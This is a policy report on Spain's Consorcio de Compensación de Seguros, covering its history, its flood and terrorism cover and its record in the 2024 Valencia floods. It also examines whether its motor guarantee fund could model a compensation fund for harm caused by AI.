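# Spain's Consorcio de Compensación de Seguros as a model for AI compensation funds

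## How the Consorcio works and how it came about

The Consorcio de Compensación de Seguros (the Consorcio) is a public insurance body under Spain's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Business. It pays for damage from floods, earthquakes, terrorism, riots and a few other events that ordinary Spanish policies don't cover, and it is funded by a small compulsory surcharge on those policies. Its other, smaller jobs include compensating the victims of uninsured and unidentified drivers and reinsuring nuclear liability. After earthquakes struck the province of Granada in August 2026, the government expected the Consorcio to pay out more than €100 million (La Moncloa, *El Gobierno prevé pagar más de 100 millones de euros en indemnizaciones*, 2026).

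Lawyers and policy researchers have proposed compensation funds for harm caused by AI systems, or public backstops, in which the government commits to paying losses above what private insurers can bear. A few cite the Consorcio as a precedent. The Consorcio has several jobs, which differ in who pays in, who receives the money and whether anybody has to be at fault, so how good a precedent it is depends on which job they have in mind. The largest is covering floods, terrorism and similar events, known in Spanish law as "extraordinary risks".

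### Why private insurers leave some risks out

An insurer collects premiums from many people and pays the few who suffer a loss. This works best when the losses are unrelated. If 10,000 homes each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of burning down in a given year, the insurer should expect ten fires a year. It will see more than twenty in fewer than one year in 500, so money for twenty is nearly always enough. If the homes instead share a valley, and a flood destroys all of them once in a thousand years on average, the average yearly loss is still ten homes. But to be safe, the insurer would have to keep enough money ready for all 10,000 the whole time. Investors want a return on money tied up like that, so the premium rises far above the average loss. Insurers can pass part of the risk to reinsurers, which are companies that insure insurers, but reinsurers also charge for tying up money.

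Scarce data make the problem worse. House fires happen every day, so actuaries can count them, but a particular province may not have had a destructive earthquake in living memory, and the future frequency of terrorism depends on what groups decide to do. Even where long records exist, conditions change. Writing from within the Consorcio, Espejo (2026) argued in *Riesgos crecientes, ¿seguros eficientes?* that catastrophe losses are growing because more people and property are exposed and the climate crisis is making the hazards worse.

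Optional flood cover also leads to adverse selection, because a household by the river is more likely to buy it than one on the hill. Claims per policy rise, so the insurer raises the price. Less exposed customers then drop out, and the price has to rise again.

Sánchez Ceballos's *La Guerra Civil española y los seguros de daños por guerra* traces riot insurance in Spain to 1910, when the authorities, at the request of two British companies, let insurers add riot damage to fire policies for an extra premium. Demand was strong, and it grew after the revolutionary unrest of 1934. Insurers competed hard for the business although they had no technical basis for estimating the claims, and some even sold war cover by special clause. When civil war broke out in July 1936, policies generally excluded war damage, but many included riot damage. The industry reckoned that if the events in Spain counted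 as a riot, every insurance company in the country was bankrupt. On 30 July a group of insurers met in Madrid and agreed not to use the word "riot" in letters to customers about what they considered a military revolt.

### From civil war claims to a permanent body

The Franco government settled those claims through a provisional fund for riot risks, which Hernández Díaz (2006) dates to 1941 (EOI, a Spanish business school, gives 1940). All policyholders were supposed to contribute so that all victims could collect. But a state that runs a compensation fund also decides who counts as a victim. Sánchez Ceballos, who went through more than 18,000 claim files, concludes that everyone paid but some did not collect, because the victors' laws on who was entitled turned insurance into a means of economic discrimination.

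The fund soon paid for more than war damage, including peacetime disasters of the 1940s such as the Santander fire, according to MAPFRE's *Insurance Compensation Consortium*. In 1944 the government set up a fund for catastrophic damage to property, and a law of December 1954 merged the existing funds into one permanent body, the Consorcio. Soriano Clavero (2023), in *Legislative story to the extraordinary risk covers*, describes the loose early cover, which extended to any extraordinary hazard that private policies did not cover. Hail and snow counted only if the insurance authority declared the event exceptional, and flood victims received 60% or 40% of their assessed loss.

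From January 1987, new regulations replaced the open-ended promise with a list of technically defined perils and changed the surcharge from a percentage of the private premium to a rate on the sum insured. The second change mattered because, under the old formula, a price war between private insurers would have cut the Consorcio's income without reducing its obligations.

Spain's entry into the European Economic Community led to the legal statute of 1990. The accession treaty required the Consorcio to give up its monopoly on extraordinary risks, and the new statute also turned it from an autonomous government agency into a state company. Since then, policyholders have been free to buy the same protection from a private insurer, but the surcharge is still compulsory. Anyone who buys private cover therefore pays twice, so few people seem to have a reason to do it.

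The text now in force, *Real Decreto Legislativo 7/2004, de 29 de octubre* (2004) from the BOE, Spain's official gazette, mostly consolidated existing law. It kept the 1990 structure and incorporated later amendments, including a 2002 reform that allowed cover for lost profits and made the Consorcio responsible for winding up failed insurers. The 2004 text also classed the Consorcio as a "public business entity", a state-owned body with its own legal personality and assets that operates under private law. A separate regulation of the same year, the BOE's *Real Decreto 300/2004, de 20 de febrero* (2004), put the cover for lost profits into effect and added cover for tornadoes and very strong winds.

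A board of up to 18 members and a president runs the Consorcio. The economy minister appoints and dismisses the members. By law, the president is the Director General of Insurance and Pension Funds, whose directorate supervises private insurers and approves the surcharge rates that the Consorcio proposes. The same official therefore leads both bodies, which simplifies coordination but somewhat reduces independent scrutiny of the rates.

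### The extraordinary-risk cover, step by step

The surcharge is compulsory on policies for fire and other property damage, motor and rail vehicles, certain financial losses such as business interruption, personal accidents, and life insurance that mainly covers death. It does not apply to farm policies under a separate agricultural scheme, or to policies for goods in transit or construction. People without a policy cannot claim compensation. According to the World Forum of Catastrophe Programmes' *Natural Catastrophes Insurance Cover* (2025), the cover reached 146.7 million policies and about 80% of homes at the end of 2024.

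This is first-party cover, which pays policyholders for their own losses. General liability policies, which pay for harm the policyholder does to others, are not on the list. Compulsory motor liability insurance is on the list, but the cover it brings is for the driver's own car. A driver with only that policy still receives the market value of the car if a flood destroys it.

**Which events count.** The natural perils are:

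- earthquakes and tsunamis
- extraordinary floods, including waves that strike the coast
- volcanic eruptions
- "atypical cyclonic storms", a category that takes in tornadoes and gusts above 120 km/h
- meteorites and other bodies falling from space

The human-caused events it covers are terrorism, rebellion, sedition, riot, civil commotion, and damage that the armed forces or police cause in peacetime. Coverage depends on how each event is defined. Water from an overflowing river counts as a flood, but rain that falls directly on a roof and leaks through does not. A landslide counts only if the rain that triggered it flooded the area at the same time.

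The Consorcio must pay compensation if the cause of the damage is on the list, and nobody has to declare a disaster first. Only wind damage needs a report from the weather service, to mark out the area where gusts passed the threshold. The regulation excludes armed conflict and most nuclear damage, but also any event that the government classifies as a "national catastrophe or calamity" because of its size and severity. On paper, the government can therefore withdraw cover in the worst case, and victims would depend on whatever aid it chose to offer.

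**How the surcharge is collected.** Private insurers collect the surcharge with the premium and pass it on, keeping 5% under the BOE's *Resolución de 28 de marzo de 2018* (2018). An insurer that pays late owes interest and forfeits the commission, and the state can enforce the debt much as it would a tax. The rate depends on what the property is used for, not where it is, so owners on high ground subsidise owners near rivers. The regulation requires tariffs that compensate across regions and degrees of exposure, though until the end of 1996 there was an extra charge for property near rivers or the sea. Because the surcharge is compulsory, low-risk owners cannot leave the pool, which deals with adverse selection. Ignoring location does create some moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the loss, because building on higher ground does not lower the surcharge.

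**Who handles the claim.** Policyholders apply to the Consorcio by telephone or online, either directly or through their insurer or broker. The Consorcio sends its own assessors, may disregard any valuation by the private insurer, and pays by bank transfer. It covers the same property for the same sums as the underlying policy.

**Deductible and waiting period.** The deductible is the part of a loss that the policyholder bears. It is zero for homes, vehicles with motor insurance and personal injury, and 7% of the damage for other property such as shops and factories. For natural perils, a property policy must also have been in effect for seven days before the event, so that people cannot wait until a storm is forecast to buy cover. The waiting period does not apply to someone who renews or switches insurer without a gap in cover, or who could not have insured the property earlier.

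Here is how it works out for a home with €200,000 of cover for building and contents together. The tariff now in force, the BOE's *Resolución de 30 de diciembre de 2025* (2025), sets the rate for homes at 0.07 per thousand of the sum insured:

€200,000 × 0.00007 = €14 a year

If a river floods the house and the assessors put the damage at €50,000, the Consorcio pays the full amount, because there is no deductible. Once insurers have deducted their commission, a year's surcharge from about 3,760 such homes funds that payment.

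The Consorcio pays less if the owner has insured too little. If the building and contents were worth €250,000, the €200,000 of cover would be only four fifths of their value, and under the ordinary rule the Consorcio would pay four fifths of the €50,000 of damage, or €40,000. A shop with the same cover pays 0.18 per thousand, or €36 a year, and would receive €46,500 for the same damage after the 7% deductible.

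### The reserve and the state guarantee

Fourteen euros is very little for flood, earthquake and terrorism cover together. The rate for homes is 0.07 per thousand, the same as in 1987. It rose to 0.092 in 1988 and returned to 0.07 in 2018. The price is low partly because contributions are compulsory and many people pay them, and partly because the Consorcio can save in quiet years for bad ones and has no shareholders who want the surplus paid out.

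The Consorcio's assets are separate from the state's, and it is funded by surcharges, premiums and investment income instead of an annual budget grant. Any surplus after claims and costs goes into a stabilisation reserve, which the statute lets the Consorcio deduct from taxable profit up to a limit. The World Forum put the reserve for extraordinary risks at around €7.1 billion in October 2025, a year after floods in Valencia that cost €4.96 billion. When the reserve grows large, the Consorcio proposes lower rates. According to the 2018 resolution, rates were cut that year to slow the reserve's growth, because claims had been moderate and the reserve was close to the level at which the board's policy calls for a review. The rate for homes fell by 13% and the rate for personal injury cover by 40%.

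The Consorcio is allowed to buy reinsurance but currently does not, because it considers its reserve large enough. This saves the reinsurers' margin but leaves Spanish policyholders to bear the losses of a very bad year, with the Spanish state as the backstop.

The state's commitment rests on article 26.2(d) of the statute, which gives the Consorcio's financial obligations the same state guarantee as the Treasury's. The wording is broad, but the clause appears in a list of rules about borrowing, so a lawyer might question whether it covers unpaid claims as well as debts. Neither Soriano Clavero's history of the scheme nor the World Forum's summary mentions the state ever having to pay under the guarantee. The Consorcio can also borrow within limits set by the annual budget law, and article 23 allows state subsidies if surcharges fall short. "Independent of the budget" describes how the Consorcio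 funds itself in normal times, but taxpayers could still have to contribute.

### The other jobs

The Consorcio has been Spain's motor guarantee fund since 1981, paying the victims of uninsured or unidentified drivers. It also sells compulsory motor insurance to drivers whom private companies turn away, and to public authorities that ask for it. In nuclear liability, it covers the shortfall when private insurers together cannot provide the legal minimum. It also reinsures nuclear risks, on terms that a ministerial order widened on 27 November 2026 (Inese, *El Consorcio amplía su cobertura de reaseguro de riesgos nucleares*, 2026). It reinsures farm insurance, with separate accounts, for risks ranging from drought-prone cereals to the removal of dead livestock (Hurtado Puerta, *Evolución del reaseguro del CCS*, 2026). It also winds up insolvent insurers, which is funded by a further surcharge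 of 0.15% of the premium on most policies other than life insurance.

Most countries give each of these tasks to a separate institution. *The CCS and its international presence*, an article in the Consorcio's own magazine, *Consorseguros*, advises against treating the Consorcio as a model for other countries. It cites the Consorcio's mixture of functions and argues that one cannot simply "export" such solutions.

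Within Spain, giving the Consorcio another task would be easier than founding a new body. Article 3.2 of its statute lets it share or reinsure risks outside its normal list when the public interest and the state of the insurance market justify it. A two-thirds majority of the board is enough to approve this. In principle, those risks could include insurance for AI systems. The government can also reduce the Consorcio's functions by decree if private insurers become willing to take them over.

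## The extraordinary-risk cover and the Valencia floods of 2024

On 29 October 2024, after torrential rain, the Poyo ravine, the Magro river and other watercourses in the province of Valencia burst their banks. Gobierno de España (2026), the Spanish government's running tally of the recovery, lists 239 deaths, nearly all in the Valencia region. The floods caused the largest loss in the Consorcio's history, so they are the best evidence of how the extraordinary-risk cover performs under strain.

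### Claims, payments and delays

By 24 August 2026, the Consorcio had received 251,696 claims, dealt with 99.6% of them and paid €4.58 billion, with some large claims still open. The Consorcio's *Comparison between the October 2024 Valencia Floods and the Main Flood Events* puts the total at €4.96 billion, including provisions for unpaid claims. It counts 209,470 valid claims, excluding those the Consorcio rejected or cancelled. In constant prices, the total is almost five times the cost of the second-worst flood, in the Basque Country in 1983, and 56% more than the cost of the ten largest floods of 1971–2023 combined.

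| Type of loss | Valid claims | Compensation (€ million) | Average per claim (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 132,357 | 1,200 | 9,069 |
| Homes | 59,252 | 1,069 | 18,045 |
| Commercial property | 12,623 | 1,322 | 104,692 |
| Industrial plant | 4,197 | 1,257 | 299,391 |
| Offices | 828 | 55 | 66,111 |
| Infrastructure | 29 | 42 | 1,431,054 |
| Death and injury | 184 | 9 | 51,543 |

Businesses made few of the claims but account for more than half of the compensation. Cars were the most common loss. *Loss Adjustment for the Valencia Floods*, by López Vilares, Morales Olmedo and colleagues, reports that the water reached a third of all registered vehicles in L'Horta Sud, the district just south of the city of Valencia. Almost all of them had cover. Villamayor Pozo (2025), in *The 2024 Valencia Floods*, attributes this to a change in 2016 that extended the surcharge to every motor policy,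 including the liability insurance that all drivers must buy.

When the floods came, the Consorcio had 292 employees and 337 regular loss adjusters, who inspect damage and estimate its cost. It received more than 208,000 claims in the first 30 days, with a peak of over 23,000 on 7 November. It hired another 492 adjusters without its usual vetting, and on 13 November it signed an agreement with Unespa, the insurers' association, that brought in 2,369 more from private companies. Thirty-eight insurers assessed 116,000 of the claims and passed them to the Consorcio for payment. Adjusters often worked from photographs and video calls, and could recommend an advance payment without visiting. For a single-storey home where the water had risen above one metre, the guideline was to advance at least 80% of the sum insured for contents.

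On 5 November, Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez announced that the first payments for vehicles would go out the next day, El Cronista reported. The Consorcio's director general, Rodríguez-Ponga Salamanca, writes in *The Floods Caused by the Cut-off Low in October–November 2024* (2025) that the Consorcio had dealt with half of the claims by mid-January 2025, 90% by mid-April and 98% by the first anniversary. Payments lagged behind these percentages, which include rejected claims, because the largest industrial losses take longest to assess. Gobierno de España (2025) put payments at €3.76 billion on 24 October 2025, about three quarters of the expected total.

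Rodríguez-Ponga Salamanca calls this extremely swift compared with similar catastrophes in other developed countries, but gives no figures for them. Most of the evidence comes from the Consorcio's own managers, who have an interest in a favourable verdict. Still, the Consorcio paid about half of a €5 billion bill within five months, starting with fewer than 300 permanent staff, and that is hard to dismiss.

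### What the floods did to the reserve and the rules

The Consorcio paid without borrowing and did not raise its surcharge rates in 2025 or 2026. A year later, its reserve still held about €7.1 billion, enough to pay for one more flood on this scale but not for two in quick succession. Six private insurance groups had issued the policies behind 55% of the losses, and without the Consorcio each would have had to pay between €300 million and €687 million.

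Smaller events have followed, including a storm named Adam in October 2026. elDiario.es' *El Consorcio de Compensación de Seguros recibe 6.500 solicitudes de indemnización* (2026) reported that the Consorcio had received 6,500 claims after the storm by 22 October, three quarters of them from the province of Valencia. Seven of the ten largest earlier floods had also struck the Valencia region, so the rest of Spain keeps subsidising that coast under the flat surcharge.

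The Consorcio became more generous after the floods. It waived the 7% deductible for firms with annual turnover below €6 million, according to *Editorial*, by its president, Fernández de Pinto. It also added 20% to the market value of cars insured only for liability, and overlooked moderate underinsurance, up to a shortfall of 30% for simple properties. The owner of a house worth €250,000 and insured for €200,000 would therefore have received the full cost of the damage instead of four fifths of it.

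These concessions sped up recovery, but they weaken the incentive to insure fully or protect a building. Villamayor Pozo himself argues that deductibles encourage prevention. López Vilares and colleagues note that many of the affected industrial estates are in flood-prone areas, where the surcharge already does nothing to discourage building.

Formal changes since then have been modest. The resolution of December 2025, published in the BOE, created a class for light personal vehicles, charged at €0.30 a year. The class takes effect when liability insurance for these vehicles becomes compulsory. Under the same resolution, holders of business-interruption policies with no time limit now pay the surcharge as if the interruption could last five years.

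### People without a policy

Anyone without an ordinary policy got nothing from the Consorcio. Fernández de Pinto describes the cover as "virtually universal", which is fair for cars, but about a fifth of homes have no insurance. Coverage was higher in the Valencia region than the national average, but Villamayor Pozo reports that fewer people had insurance in rural areas, where recovery was slower and depended more on direct aid.

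If the owners' association of a block of flats had a policy, that policy paid for the shared parts of the building and for structural damage to flats without their own insurance. If the association had none, the Consorcio paid each insured owner for their flat and their share of the common areas. Owners with no policy received nothing for either, so the building could lack the money to repair shared parts such as the staircase.

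Uninsured households had to turn to public aid. By August 2026, the central government had paid €155 million for damage to homes and belongings, about a seventh of the Consorcio's bill for homes. The government's headline figure of €8.07 billion in "aid and subsidies" overstates the public contribution because it includes the Consorcio's €4.58 billion, which came from policyholders.

The floods revived the idea of compulsory cover. *GILC'S VIEW*, a CIR Magazine column from a network of insurance lawyers, proposes that every property owner contribute through the property tax to a scheme run by the Consorcio. It predicts that uninsured victims will otherwise sue insurers and the Consorcio, and it argues that a broader base would reduce the cost for everyone. It cites compulsory motor insurance as proof that universal participation works.

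The experience with cars in Valencia supports that last point. The promised saving is less certain, because newly insured homes would bring claims as well as contributions. The average cost would fall only if those homes were less exposed than the rest, or if the scheme spread its fixed costs over more properties. A property tax would also leave out tenants' belongings and the stock of firms that rent their premises. Without an underlying policy, somebody would have to decide how much each building is insured for.

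The surcharge is a small part of the cost of a home policy, so its price is a weak objection. The rest of the premium is presumably what keeps people from buying insurance, and a separate charge for catastrophe cover would spare them that expense. In their articles on the floods, the Consorcio's managers do not call for compulsory insurance, but they advise people to buy it and check that the sums insured are high enough.

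### Would the cover pay for harm caused by AI?

The Consorcio's cover depends on whether one of the events on its list of perils occurred. It could therefore already cover a loss involving an AI system, although AI itself is not on the list.

Terrorism is the most obvious route to cover for damage involving AI. The 2004 regulation defines it as violent action intended to destabilise the political system or to cause fear and insecurity. If a bomb wrecks a shop, its owner claims from the Consorcio in the same way as after a flood. The same should hold if attackers used an AI system to make a chemical plant explode, since the definition depends on violence and purpose and does not mention tools. It is less clear whether a purely digital attack counts as "violent". Damage that an AI system did without anyone's instruction would be even harder to fit within the definition, because a court would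 have to decide whether there was any purpose at all.

Two other perils could apply. If a fabricated video set off a riot, the Consorcio would pay for the smashed windows, because it covers riot damage whatever the cause of the riot. It also covers damage by the armed forces in peacetime, which would probably include a military drone crashing into a house because its software failed. This is the closest the current rules come to covering an AI accident.

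The Consorcio's cover excludes most other harm from AI. It pays for physical damage, death and injury, and for the lost profits that follow from physical damage. It would not pay a company whose files an attacker has encrypted, or a pensioner who sends savings to a fraudster with a cloned voice, because their losses are purely financial. The standard policy clause also excludes losses from a cut in the outside electricity supply, so a restaurant whose freezers failed after an attack on the grid would get nothing. A warehouse fire started by a faulty AI controller is ordinary fire damage, which the private insurer would normally cover unless the policy excludes AI.

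Parliament or the government could add a new peril, but "damage caused by AI" would be difficult to define. A flood has a date and a place, and in Valencia adjusters could advance money based on the water level in a street, which accounted for much of the speed of payment. With AI, two identical losses might have different causes, and someone would have to examine logs and software to tell them apart. A definition would work better if it named a particular event, such as a failure of many systems that rely on the same model, and set a threshold that an independent body could confirm, as the weather service does for wind speed.

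Even then, the money would go to policyholders, who may not be the people harmed. The Consorcio pays for death and injury only through life and accident policies, so they made up just 0.2% of compensation in Valencia, even though the disaster killed 239 people. Someone who loses a job or a loan because of a faulty automated decision is unlikely to hold any policy that could carry a surcharge.

The World Forum of Catastrophe Programmes notes that the Consorcio's personal injury cover applies to events anywhere in the world, so a Spanish policyholder hurt abroad can claim. But a foreigner with no Spanish policy cannot, which is another difficulty for an AI fund because a widely used model could fail in dozens of countries on the same day.

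### Should potential victims pay?

No company causes heavy rain, so it seems reasonable for the people exposed to floods to share the cost. With AI, there is often a developer and a deploying firm that earn revenue from the system. A surcharge on home and car insurance would make the public pay for a risk that those companies create and profit from. It would also give the companies less reason to be careful, since their contribution would be the same however safe their products were.

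One advantage of the surcharge is that each policyholder would pay little, because the base is broad. An extra €1 a year on every policy the Consorcio covers would raise about €147 million. Victims would not need to identify the company responsible, prove that it was at fault or wait for a judgment. A fund with its own income could also pay when a developer has gone bankrupt or is beyond the reach of Spanish courts.

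At €147 million a year, and without interest, a reserve large enough to pay the Valencia bill would take 34 years to build. A serious AI accident could happen much sooner, and the state would then have to lend or guarantee the difference.

A fund financed by AI companies could compensate victims as quickly as one financed by the public, and without lawsuits, if victims did not have to prove fault. Charging the public is easiest to defend when no company can reasonably be made to pay, such as when an unknown attacker misuses a model that anyone can download. When the developer is known and solvent, the surcharge mainly saves the developer money.

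## The motor guarantee fund and Spanish proposals for an AI fund

When a driver hits someone, the driver's insurer usually pays. If the driver is uninsured or flees, the victim can claim from the Consorcio in its role as motor guarantee fund. *Los riesgos generados por la inteligencia artificial* (Macanás Vicente, 2024) proposes an AI fund modelled on this role rather than on the Consorcio's flood and terrorism cover.

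### When the Consorcio pays for a road accident

Spanish drivers are strictly liable for the injuries they cause, so the victim does not have to prove fault. A driver escapes liability only by showing that the victim alone was to blame, or that the cause was force majeure unconnected with the driving or the vehicle. Mechanical defects don't count as force majeure, so a driver whose brakes fail is still liable. Liability for property damage follows the ordinary rules, which generally require fault.

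Owners must insure this liability for up to €70 million per accident for injuries and €15 million for property. The BOE's *Ley 5/2025, de 24 de julio* (2025), which brought Spanish motor insurance into line with a new EU directive, sets out when the Consorcio pays instead, up to the same limits. The main cases are accidents in Spain caused by a vehicle that is:

- uninsured
- stolen
- unidentified
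- insured with a company that has become insolvent
- used deliberately to cause harm

The rules are tighter for unidentified vehicles. The Consorcio pays for injuries, but it pays for property damage only if the same accident also caused death, permanent disability or a temporary incapacity with more than three days in hospital. Even then, regulations may make the victim bear up to €500 of that damage. Passengers get nothing if the Consorcio proves they knew the vehicle was stolen or uninsured.

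Victims claim directly from the Consorcio, which has three months to make a reasoned offer or explain why it can't. If the Consorcio and an insurer disagree about which of them should pay, the Consorcio pays first. If the insurer turns out to be liable, it must repay the Consorcio with interest at 1.25 times the legal rate. This rule would be useful for AI accidents, where the developer, the firm using the system and the maker of the hardware may each have an insurer with a reason to blame the others.

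After paying, the Consorcio can recover the money from whoever was liable, under its right of recourse. It can pursue the owner and driver of an uninsured vehicle, a thief and any accomplices, or someone who used a vehicle as a weapon. When an insurer based elsewhere in the European Economic Area fails, the Consorcio reclaims the money from the equivalent body in that country.

Insured drivers finance all this through a surcharge of 1.5% on the premium for compulsory liability cover, or €3 on a premium of €200. The rate was 2% until July 2016. The BOE's *Resolución de 31 de mayo de 2016* (2016) attributes the cut to a fall in claims. Traffic authorities had been using the Consorcio's database of insured vehicles to catch owners without cover, private companies had become more willing to insure all applicants, and few insurers had failed. Uninsured vehicles and failed insurers had historically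 cost the fund the most, and unidentified and stolen vehicles far less.

The surcharge therefore falls on people who create the same kind of risk, although careful, insured drivers pay for those who break the law. It is low partly because number plates, the database and police checks keep most vehicles insured and identifiable.

### Adding electric scooters

Law 5/2025 also extended the system to new machines by widening the definition of a motor vehicle. Apart from rail vehicles and wheelchairs, the definition now covers almost anything that moves over the ground by mechanical power alone and can exceed 25 km/h, or 14 km/h if it weighs more than 25 kg. Owners of newly covered vehicles got six months to buy insurance. During that time the authorities could not fine them, but their vehicles counted as uninsured, so the Consorcio had to pay their victims and could then recover the money from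 those liable.

Slower and lighter machines, including many electric scooters, remained outside the definition. The law created a separate class for them, "light personal vehicles", which carry one person and run only on electric motors. It made liability insurance compulsory for this class too, which EU law permits but does not require.

*Proyecto de Real Decreto por el que se aprueba el Reglamento*, a draft regulation from the Ministerio de Economía, Comercio y Empresa, sets out the details. The compulsory cover is €6.45 million per accident for injuries and €1.3 million for property, less than for cars. If two insurers refuse an owner, the Consorcio sells the policy itself unless it can find another company to do so. As the guarantee fund, it pays only for injuries that need medical care. The victim doesn't have to show that the person responsible cannot or will not pay.

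If the scooter is unidentified, the draft requires some evidence that a scooter was involved in the accident. Otherwise, anybody who tripped on a pavement could claim that a scooter had caused the fall. An AI fund would need a similar rule, and the evidence would be harder to find if software caused the harm and nobody witnessed it.

Owners can insure a scooter only once it has a certificate, an entry in the register of the traffic authority (DGT) and an identifying label. The draft gave 2 January 2026 as its starting date, but the register was late. The DGT's notice *Inscripción y registro de vehículos de movilidad personal* explained that the technical work was complete but the decree authorising registration was still being processed. The decree took effect on 30 January, according to the law firm GA-P's newsletter *Automocion n.o 30* (2026).

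The insurance directorate set a surcharge of 1.5% of the premium to finance the guarantee fund, the same rate as for cars, in a resolution published in the BOE. It set the rate before scooter insurance became compulsory, so it could not have used claims under compulsory policies. If the rate proves wrong, the directorate can easily change it by another resolution.

Spain could add a class of AI systems in the same way if it could define the class as clearly. Delivery robots would be fairly easy to define, because each is a physical object with an owner, a weight and a top speed. Software that thousands of firms copy, modify and run on rented servers has no obvious unit to register or insure.

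### Macanás Vicente's proposal

Macanás Vicente, who teaches law at the University of Murcia, considers insurance the best main tool for dealing with harm caused by AI, but an incomplete one. Insurers struggle to assess the risk because the behaviour of AI systems is hard to predict. Even when insurance is compulsory, policies exclude some losses and some people go uninsured. He therefore proposes a fund for damage that the ordinary liability system fails to compensate, and cites the Consorcio's motor guarantee fund as the precedent.

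The fund could supplement compulsory insurance, as the Consorcio does for cars, or replace it. Macanás Vicente reasons that insurance will never reach every case. A system that aims to compensate every victim therefore needs a fund, but it could do without compulsory insurance.

However, a fund that replaced insurance could not raise money the way the Consorcio does. The motor surcharge is a percentage of the premium, and insurers can collect it because every owner has to buy a policy. A standalone fund would need a separate tax or levy and a way to calculate what each company owes.

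He also thinks that a fund has less need than an insurer for a register of AI systems. To claim on a policy, a victim has to find out which system caused the harm and who insured it. If a fund covered whatever other schemes leave out, the victim would only have to link the harm to a type of system it covers. The fund could pay even if nobody identified the particular system, as the Consorcio does after a hit-and-run.

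That benefits victims, but the motor fund can afford it partly because unidentified vehicles account for little of its costs. Without a register, unidentified AI systems could become the norm, and an AI fund would have nobody to recover its money from. Companies would also have less reason to make their systems traceable. A register may therefore be worth having to keep the fund solvent, even if it isn't needed to pay claims.

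Macanás Vicente suggests that separate funds could cover different types of AI, and that governments could split or merge them as they learn more about the risks. Companies with safer systems, judged by objective features, could pay less. This would encourage safety directly, whereas the Consorcio's 1.5% does so only through the insurer's pricing of the policy.

A fund would not have to earn a profit for insurers, but it would lack their expertise and their network for spreading risk. An insurer may refuse to cover a risk it cannot estimate, whereas a fund can start paying with whatever money it has. If losses far exceeded the forecast, the fund could not compensate everyone, but the system would survive.

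He sees a particular use for a fund in the years before insurance becomes compulsory. The AI liability directive that the European Commission proposed in 2022 would have allowed time to gather experience before deciding on compulsory insurance, leaving victims without that cover in the meantime. A fund could pay them during those years, then return any surplus to its contributors once insurance took over. The Consorcio covered newly defined motor vehicles for six months for the same reason, but that period was short and the owners already knew what insurance they would have to buy.

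He has doubts about a fund because calculating the right size for it takes the same actuarial methods that don't work for insurers. If the estimate is too low, the fund will run out of money and compensation will stop. Capping payments would leave victims undercompensated, and insuring the fund against insolvency would again require finding an insurer for an unknown risk.

The state could finance the whole fund, or the companies that would otherwise have bought insurance could pay for it. A third option is to make everyone in the production and sales chain strictly liable but exempt those who contribute a set amount. Macanás Vicente finds no decisive legal or economic argument for any of these options and expects the choice to be political. He adds that whoever pays an insurance premium, the final user bears the cost through the price, and that final users could in time be the whole population.

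The exemption is the riskiest of these options. An uninsured driver who causes an accident must repay the Consorcio, which gives drivers a reason to buy insurance. A developer that had bought an exemption would owe nothing more after an accident, however large, unless the law made exceptions for carelessness.

If the fund ran short, he suggests, the state could add money or provide help in kind, such as health care. A wholly public scheme might not need to accumulate capital, because it could pay claims from the annual budget, as a state can pay pensions. Because AI risks cross borders, he also suggests a common European fund, or an emergency European contribution when a national fund is exhausted, and compares this sharing of risk with the EU's joint borrowing. States could recover some of the cost from those responsible, where they can find them, and from special taxes on the companies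 that would otherwise have paid premiums. If governments did none of this, victims who applied after the money ran out would bear their own losses, an outcome he still considers better than having no fund or insurance.

He also describes a private version for markets with a few large AI producers. They could own the fund jointly, pool their data and invest the capital. They would have a reason to prevent accidents because they would be paying for each other's. He mentions oil companies as a precedent but admits it may not be convincing. A private fund would protect victims only against a company's insolvency. It would not settle who was liable unless a law required it to pay regardless.

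When the Consorcio pays for injuries caused by a missing or uninsured driver, the law already makes that driver liable. Macanás Vicente's fund would also pay where liability law gives the victim nothing, which makes it partly a no-fault compensation fund. The motor fund's record is therefore poor evidence of what his fund would cost.

### A hit-and-run by a delivery robot

Suppose a car hits a pedestrian on a crossing and drives away before anyone notes the number plate. She spends five nights in hospital with a broken leg, and her €900 phone is destroyed. Once she shows that an unidentified vehicle caused the accident, the Consorcio compensates her for the injury according to the statutory scale. Because she was in hospital for more than three days, it also pays for the phone, less a deductible of at most €500. If she had spent only two nights in hospital and had no lasting disability, it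 would have paid nothing for the phone.

Now suppose she was on the pavement and an unidentified delivery robot knocked her over. The robot weighs 35 kg and has a top speed of 6 km/h. It is too slow to be a motor vehicle under Law 5/2025, and it isn't a light personal vehicle because it carries no passenger, so the Consorcio would owe her nothing. She would have public health care, but she would have to find the operator before she could be compensated for lost earnings or pain.

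If the same robot could reach 20 km/h, it would appear to meet the definition of a motor vehicle, and the Consorcio would have to pay as it does for the car. Whether the Consorcio pays would then depend on the robot's top speed, even if the software and the injury were the same. A court might still have to decide who counts as the driver, because the law makes the driver liable.

Under Macanás Vicente's scheme she could claim for the slower robot too. Security footage showing a delivery robot might be enough, provided that the fund covered that type of machine. A fund limited to harm "caused by AI" would have to investigate further, because an employee might have been steering the robot by remote control or a wheel might have come off. A fund for accidents involving delivery robots could pay without establishing the cause. Motor law is similarly simple because a defect in the vehicle is not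 an excuse.

### The European debate

The comparison between robots and cars goes back at least to a European Parliament resolution of 16 February 2017. Parliament asked the Commission to consider compulsory insurance for certain robots, with a fund for damage that no policy covered. Those who paid into the fund might have limited liability, and a number in an EU register would link each robot to its fund. Macanás Vicente's proposal is very similar, though he gives less weight to the register. His bibliography includes chapters that Spanish lawyers wrote in the years after the resolution, among them Díaz Alabart (2018) on robots and civil liability and Badillo Arias (2019) on compulsory insurance for robots.

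The Commission's 2022 proposal was more cautious. Victims would still have had to sue, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm. The proposal left strict liability and compulsory insurance to a later review. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A temporary fund like the one Macanás Vicente had in mind would now have no planned insurance scheme to replace it.

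In a July 2025 study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, Andrea Bertolini favoured strict liability for high-risk AI systems. A guarantee fund pays what somebody else owes, so it would work much better under that rule. If liability depended on fault, the fund would have to establish whether an unknown operator had been careless with an unknown system.

The EU's revised product liability directive, which applies from December 2026, partly fills the gap. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault, although the victim generally has to prove the defect. It also allows member states to compensate victims through a fund, preferably one not financed by public revenue, when no company can be held liable or the liable company is insolvent. Spain could therefore set up a fund for those cases without waiting for another European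 law.

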